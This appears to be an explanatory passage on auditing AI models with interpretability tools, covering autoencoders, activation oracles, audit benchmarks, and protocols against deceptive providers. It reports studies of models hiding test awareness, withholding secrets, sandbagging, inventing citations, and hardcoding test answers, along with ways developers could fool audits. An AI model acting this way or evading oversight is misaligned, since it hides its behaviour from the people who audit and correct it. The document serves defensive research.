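Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the verbalizer and reconstructor first need training on examples. To create these examples, the team had another Claude model read text snippets and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one.

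This method describes a whole activation at one moment, while the labeling methods in earlier sections describe a single feature. It is useful when an auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

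There is also some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

The same audit used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. They became more common when the team pushed the model's activations toward "this is a test", and usually less common when the team made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues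 that these checks don't show that the model believed anything about being tested, because an activation that only registered an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way.

In a more demanding trial, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data that caused the misbehavior, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it.

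### Good reconstructions from false statements

The descriptions contain many false statements, called confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of thematic claims were true, compared with 24% of claims about details. The team therefore looks for themes that recur over several words and tries to confirm important findings by other means.

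The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all wrong. The descriptions were still informative. A second model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered between 79% and 86% of questions about the texts, covering matters such as topic and grammatical tense.

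Training doesn't prevent this because the loss doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "cats" for text about dogs and "dogs" for text about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and recover every activation perfectly, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong every time.

One experiment, which Lek and colleagues discuss, came surprisingly close to this. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one, Claude wrote its usual guesses for the first round of training. For the other, they instructed Claude to make every statement false. An AI judge then rated the finished descriptions:

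| First round of training | Reconstruction score | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, it reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one. The main training even made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less truthful.

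The false descriptions may have worked because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last word, it scored 0.67. The falsehoods may also have followed a pattern the reconstructor could decode, as in the example of cats and dogs.

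In an audit, a developer could therefore supply an autoencoder with an excellent reconstruction score and misleading descriptions. Training would remove some kinds of tampering, though. In a related experiment, the researchers ended every training example with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The main training removed the sentence completely within 100 of about 780 rounds, presumably because words that never change carry no information about the activation. False statements can survive if they vary with the text.

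Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description truthfully says "horizontal". That rules out half the possibilities, but left and right cancel out, so their average is zero. For activations of length 1, the best achievable loss is

2 − 2 × (length of the average activation that fits the description)

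This is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for it. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor has to recover the activation from a noisy copy, and knowing "horizontal" helps it do that. Flow-NLA limited the growth of false claims on three models but didn't eliminate them.

Truthful details matter most when an auditor has to choose between two similar explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one autoencoder's own reconstructor to judge pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be due to chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. An auditor deciding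 whether a model was confused or deceptive faces this harder kind of choice.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained for accuracy directly by having a second model reward claims that the text supported and penalize claims that it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially when they did this for a short period at the end of training, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them harder to contradict. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so it can't cover claims about the model's intentions, which are usually what an auditor wants to know.

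### Oracles that don't report what they detect

An explainer can make false statements even when no deception is involved. If it is built from the subject model, it may also inherit the subject's tendency to withhold certain information.

The clearest test involves activation oracles. Anthropic describes these as language models that take the activations of another model, the subject, along with a question such as "What is the secret word?" and answer in plain language. An oracle is typically a copy of the subject. On three of four tests that involved uncovering something in a fine-tuned model, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method. But an oracle can also make inferences that the subject did not. For example, it might combine several facts about a user that are present in the subject's activations and answer that the user is Irish.

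In those tests, the oracles had learned from the original model, before anyone gave it a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, asked what happens when an oracle learns from the secretive model itself. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without ever writing it. Then they trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked each oracle for the word:

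| Oracle trained on | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The last oracle was the worst at naming that secret, even though it had the most experience with it. It did poorly only on that word. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" could still name "moon" in another model much more often than "leaf".

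The oracle detected the word but had learned not to report it. A simple classifier could still find the word in the oracle's activations, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracle may have picked up the subject's tendency not to reveal the word, or learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and so never helped to answer a question.

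These figures come from models that gave hints. With models trained to refuse, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. The models were also all versions of Qwen3-8B with artificial secrets. Still, nobody designed these blind spots, and a developer who tried to create one could presumably make it more effective.

Anthropic's trial with the misbehaving model produced evidence of the opposite effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built that autoencoder from the misbehaving model, and its descriptions sometimes named the fictional research that had taught the model to misbehave. They suggest that the copy's own knowledge helped. Copying the subject can therefore either reveal a secret or suppress it, and an auditor has no obvious way to predict which will happen.

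An auditor can avoid part of the problem by using an explainer built from an earlier version of the subject. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unchanged verbalizers named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve fine-tuned models. That is frequent enough for an auditor to notice if they sample many positions. But the auditor needs a version from before the developer hid anything, and none exists if the secret dates from the model's original training.

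Nobody appears to have repeated the oracle experiment with steered images. It would be fairly simple to fine-tune a vision-language model to avoid mentioning buses, steer its encoder toward buses over a white picture, and see whether the model's description leaves them out. The original language model could then describe the same activations for comparison.

### Versions that handle images

No published natural language autoencoder appears to work on images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on activations from text, and the later papers do the same. Several other methods describe a vision-language model's activations in words, but they read those activations while the model processes a picture, so a doctored one can still affect the result.

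An early example, *Visual Latent Captioning* (2025), describes each layer of an image encoder in natural language. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) starts from a question, such as which word best describes an object's color. It approximates the language model's answer as a linear function of the encoder's activations to find the directions that represent each color. With a single example picture, the method picked the right color out of four 69% of the time, compared with 55% for a conventional classifier trained on 16 labeled examples. Because the method needs so few pictures, an attacker would have few to alter.

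In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found that the attention heads vision-language models use to read text in pictures can also help describe objects. They redirected these heads to parts of a picture without text. When they pointed the heads at a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". They also combined the heads' weights into one matrix that turns the activation for any image patch into likely words.

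The matrix gives "cloud" for a patch of sky and "pathway" for a patch containing the printed word "PATHWAY". So if someone painted "AMBULANCE" on a bus, this method would probably report "ambulance" for the painted patches, even if no separate explainer had been shown the picture. That would correctly describe what the activations contain, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether a bus feature responds to the word. Disabling these heads to keep misleading words out would be a poor defense, because the model seems to use the same heads to name what is in the image.

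## Audits where the audited party can touch the evidence

An auditor can keep doctored images away from the explainer, but the developer still supplies the model and often the explainer. How far to trust an audit therefore depends on who controls each part of it. In Srivastava and colleagues' scenario of an audit for skin-color neurons, the developer supplies the probing images. The auditor's only protection is to inspect them for tampering, which doesn't work if the changes are invisible.

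### Who controls what

| Developer controls | What the developer could do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing images | Remove or perturb photographs, or add words, instructions or patches | Scoring on the auditor's own photographs |
| Scoring images | Make a false label score well | Any fresh photographs |
| Explainer | Make it misdescribe genuine exemplars | Another company's explainer |
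| Weights | Retrain the model so that a feature's exemplars change | Photographs further down the ranking, and tests of the model's decisions |
| The computer that runs the model | Report false activations | Cases where the auditor already knows the answer |

An audited party gains nothing by controlling the scoring images alone, but doing so removes the main protection against doctored probing images. Controlling the weights also makes the image attacks easier.

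Even if the auditor chooses the images, the explainer and the scoring method, the developer could still mislead the auditor by altering the model. But the alteration has to work on images the developer has never seen, which is harder than doctoring a known set.

The last row, where the model runs only on the developer's servers, is the worst for the auditor. Independent photographs offer little protection there, because the developer can recognize the audit and return whatever numbers it likes.

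### A false label without a culprit

Experiments on labeling pipelines show that a developer could tamper successfully, at least for neurons in older image classifiers. Nobody appears to have documented a developer doing this in a real audit.

There is much better evidence that ordinary features mislead auditors without any tampering. Researchers keep finding examples in unaltered models, such as the carton neuron labeled "cat" and the background features whose exemplars made them look like animal features. Random noise in the images can also change labels, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that sending the images over a network could introduce it. If a label changes when the auditor switches to clean photographs, that is a reason to ask the developer questions, but it doesn't prove dishonesty.

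A subject model might also behave differently if it knows that someone is examining it. The evidence for this comes from language models, some of which recognize tests. Researchers have trained others to underperform on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only converse with such models failed to identify them. Language models asked to label features can also mislabel them to protect a model.

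No one seems to have observed anything similar in the features of a vision model. An ordinary image classifier computes the same activations whenever it receives the same picture, so it could behave differently in an audit only if the audit's pictures differed from its usual input. An auditor can reduce this risk by using pictures that resemble that input.

### Do auditing tools help?

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how much interpretability tools help someone audit a language model. None involves images or doctored evidence, so they test the tools under easier conditions than Srivastava and colleagues' scenario.

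Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One task was to decide whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it, and the rule depended on between one and four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to cite a false rule based on other facts, and a third had no training in explanation. GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and guessed the rule. GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 new cases. The percentages of correct predictions were:

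| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself honestly. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, which estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, helped consistently. Each average has a margin of error of about two points, so it is unclear whether misleading explanations lowered accuracy. They did have some effect on GPT-5.1, which named facts from the false rule more often than chance would predict.

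Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a fact belonged to the rule. The figure was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the other tools they analyzed. A sparse autoencoder can show that the model is processing the car's color without showing whether color affects the decision. Similarly, a correct label for a skin-color neuron in a vision model wouldn't tell the auditor whether the neuron affects anyone's treatment.

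The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the observed decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. If an honest explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero even for a perfect tool. A tool can therefore look useful in a demonstration only because nobody first asked the model to explain its answers.

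AuditBench sets the harder task of finding a problem without knowing what kind it is. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behavior, 56 models in total. Each model learned its behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training against confessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

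With ordinary chat alone, Haiku succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the subject's internals, by having another model write many text fragments for the subject to continue. Tools that used the subject's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

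Sometimes a tool found the right evidence, but Haiku didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku kept asking generic coding questions. An auditor could therefore miss the relevant feature even if all 131,072 labels were correct. Other tools created false leads. Steering models toward honesty made some admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators may need less help.

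The behavior in both benchmarks was planted, which may make it easier to find. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether such edits would change a model's behavior, either from the transcript alone or with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

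None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second subject model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behavior is easier to detect because it often activates an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already visible in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know whether it matters. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

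They also re-examined published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the discovery of why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. This weakens the discoveries as evidence that the tool was necessary, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The study didn't test gradients, and it excluded steering because changing a model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. An auditor has no reason to exclude steering. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, and ideally verifying them by changing the prompt or the activations.

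### Hiding which answers count

Auditors who can't run the model themselves depend on the provider's answers, and a provider that knows which questions matter can prepare its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta hadn't introduced systematic screening.

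A provider may need very few false answers to pass an audit. Suppose a regulator compares the rates at which a lender's model approves two groups and allows a gap of up to ε. If the true gap is d and the smaller group has n people, the provider has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers. With 200 people in each group, two false answers can reduce the measured gap by one percentage point.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol hides which answers the auditor will read. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of cases. The provider records the model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which makes later changes detectable. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Each lookup takes about a tenth of a second in a one-gibibyte database.

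The sample also includes a few cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. If a fraction s of the provider's answers is false, and the auditor has k of these checks, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − qs)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognize a check as a check.

In one experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, a provider wanted to hide half of a racial gap. In an ordinary audit, the provider had to falsify 39 of 1,389 answers. Godinot and colleagues estimated that under the new protocol it would have to falsify 156 of 2,778, which doubles the false share from 2.8% to 5.6%. With 20 checks, the chance of detection rose from 37% to 60%. In a dataset of tweets, where the gap was small and the minority group made up only 8% of the cases, even 50 checks caught the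 provider less than 3% of the time.

The COMPAS estimate assumes a very cautious provider. Falsifying 156 answers erases the whole gap, although passing only requires halving it. The paper's formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, not the smallest such number. A rough calculation, which treats the gap in the sample as normally distributed, suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing. Twenty checks would then catch the provider about 42% of the time, only slightly more often than in the ordinary audit.

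No one appears to have applied the protocol to feature labels. It could help with scoring, because a developer could commit to a neuron's activations on 50,000 photographs without knowing which ones the auditor would use. It is less suited to choosing exemplars, since finding the highest activations means reading all of them. It also wouldn't help against doctored photographs or a retrained model, because the developer could report every activation truthfully and still mislead the auditor.

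### What the Illinois law gives auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. The law covers models that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and come from companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so most image classifiers fall outside it.

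These audits check whether the developer has met its obligations, such as following its own published safety framework. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check this. The audit provisions don't mention the model's weights, its activations, or a right to query it. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, but the law doesn't settle the question.

The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These rules protect trade secrets and security, but they could prevent an auditor from running the model on independent computers or sending exemplars to another company's explainer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The report must describe the auditor's methods and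 the kind of information reviewed. Unless the developer redacts that part, readers should be able to tell whether the auditor examined the model or only documents about it.

### Auditing one neuron

In this example, a classifier flags people in store footage for a guard's attention. The developer's report labels one of its neurons "backpacks", but an auditor suspects that the neuron also responds to dark skin. The auditor has a copy of the weights and can run and edit the model. All the results are invented.

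The auditor collects 2,000 photographs of people from sources the developer didn't choose and sets 500 aside. Running the other 1,500 through the model takes minutes, but finding pictures that resemble store footage and getting permission to use them could take weeks. Of the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most, 12 show backpacks and three show dark-skinned people without backpacks. New photographs protect the audit against any tampering with the developer's image set, but not against retraining that changed which kinds of picture rank highest. The auditor therefore also looks at 15 photographs chosen at random from all those that activate the neuron.

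The auditor tests the developer's label on the 500 withheld photographs. The neuron fires on 60 of them, including 40 of the 42 that show backpacks. The label's precision is 40/42, or 95%, but its recall is only 40/60, or 67%. A test that measured only precision would have passed it. The auditor can use the withheld set properly only once, because if these photographs help the auditor write a better label, a fair test of that label requires new ones. The test would also miss anything absent from the auditor's sources, since both sets came from the same places.

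Next, the auditor shows the exemplars to explainers from two different companies, with and without any written words. This costs very little for one neuron. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations of single behaviors cost $1 to $2 each, and at that price a layer of 131,072 features would cost between $131,000 and $262,000. A second explainer can catch a misreading by the first, but not a mistake that both make. Here, both might avoid mentioning skin color if their developers had trained them not to comment on people's race. The auditor should therefore look at these 30 photographs personally, which is feasible for one neuron but not for a whole layer.

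A causal check then shows whether the neuron affects anyone's treatment. The auditor fixes its activation at its average value and runs the 1,500 photographs again. Among people without backpacks, the share marked for attention changes as follows:

| | Original model | Neuron held at its average |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned people | 18% | 11% |
| Light-skinned people | 8% | 8% |

The neuron accounts for seven points of the ten-point gap. This step needs almost no computing, but it requires permission to edit the model while it runs, which an auditor might not get. It would also miss other neurons that carry the same information, including any that account for the remaining three points.

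To cover those, the auditor could manipulate the concept throughout a layer instead of in one neuron. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, do this for language models. They find the direction that represents a concept such as gender, remove whatever amount of it the input has produced, and add a fixed amount:

new activation = old activation − its component along the direction + λ × direction

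They vary λ and measure how much the decision changes. In four simulated settings, including credit scoring and college admissions, they found that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where changing the wording of the input had suggested little or no dependence. The method might also work on vision models, but they didn't test it on any. An auditor using a skin-color direction would also have to check that the direction didn't include something correlated with skin color, such as lighting.

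In the last step, the auditor searches for anything else the neuron detects. The auditor removes every photograph with a backpack from the 1,500 and ranks the rest again. Now nearly all of the top 15 show dark-skinned people. To rule out clothing or background, the auditor uses an image editor to change only the skin tone in 20 photographs, and the neuron's average activation rises from 1.2 to 7.5. The auditor then also removes the photographs of dark-skinned people and repeats the process until no remaining photograph activates the neuron strongly. In each round, someone must tag every photograph that fits the current label, and tagging errors can make an old cause look like a new one.

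This search can find only what the photographs contain. If something that activates the neuron appears in one photograph in 10,000, a sample of 1,500 has about a 14% chance of including it. If the auditor finds nothing further in 1,500 randomly chosen photographs, they can be 95% confident that any remaining cause appears in fewer than about 0.2% of such photographs. A pattern planted by the developer, such as a particular print on a shirt, might not appear in any of them. To look for such a pattern, the auditor would have to generate pictures that activate the neuron. In the earlier planted-trigger study, people using the best single tool of this kind identified the trigger less than half the time.
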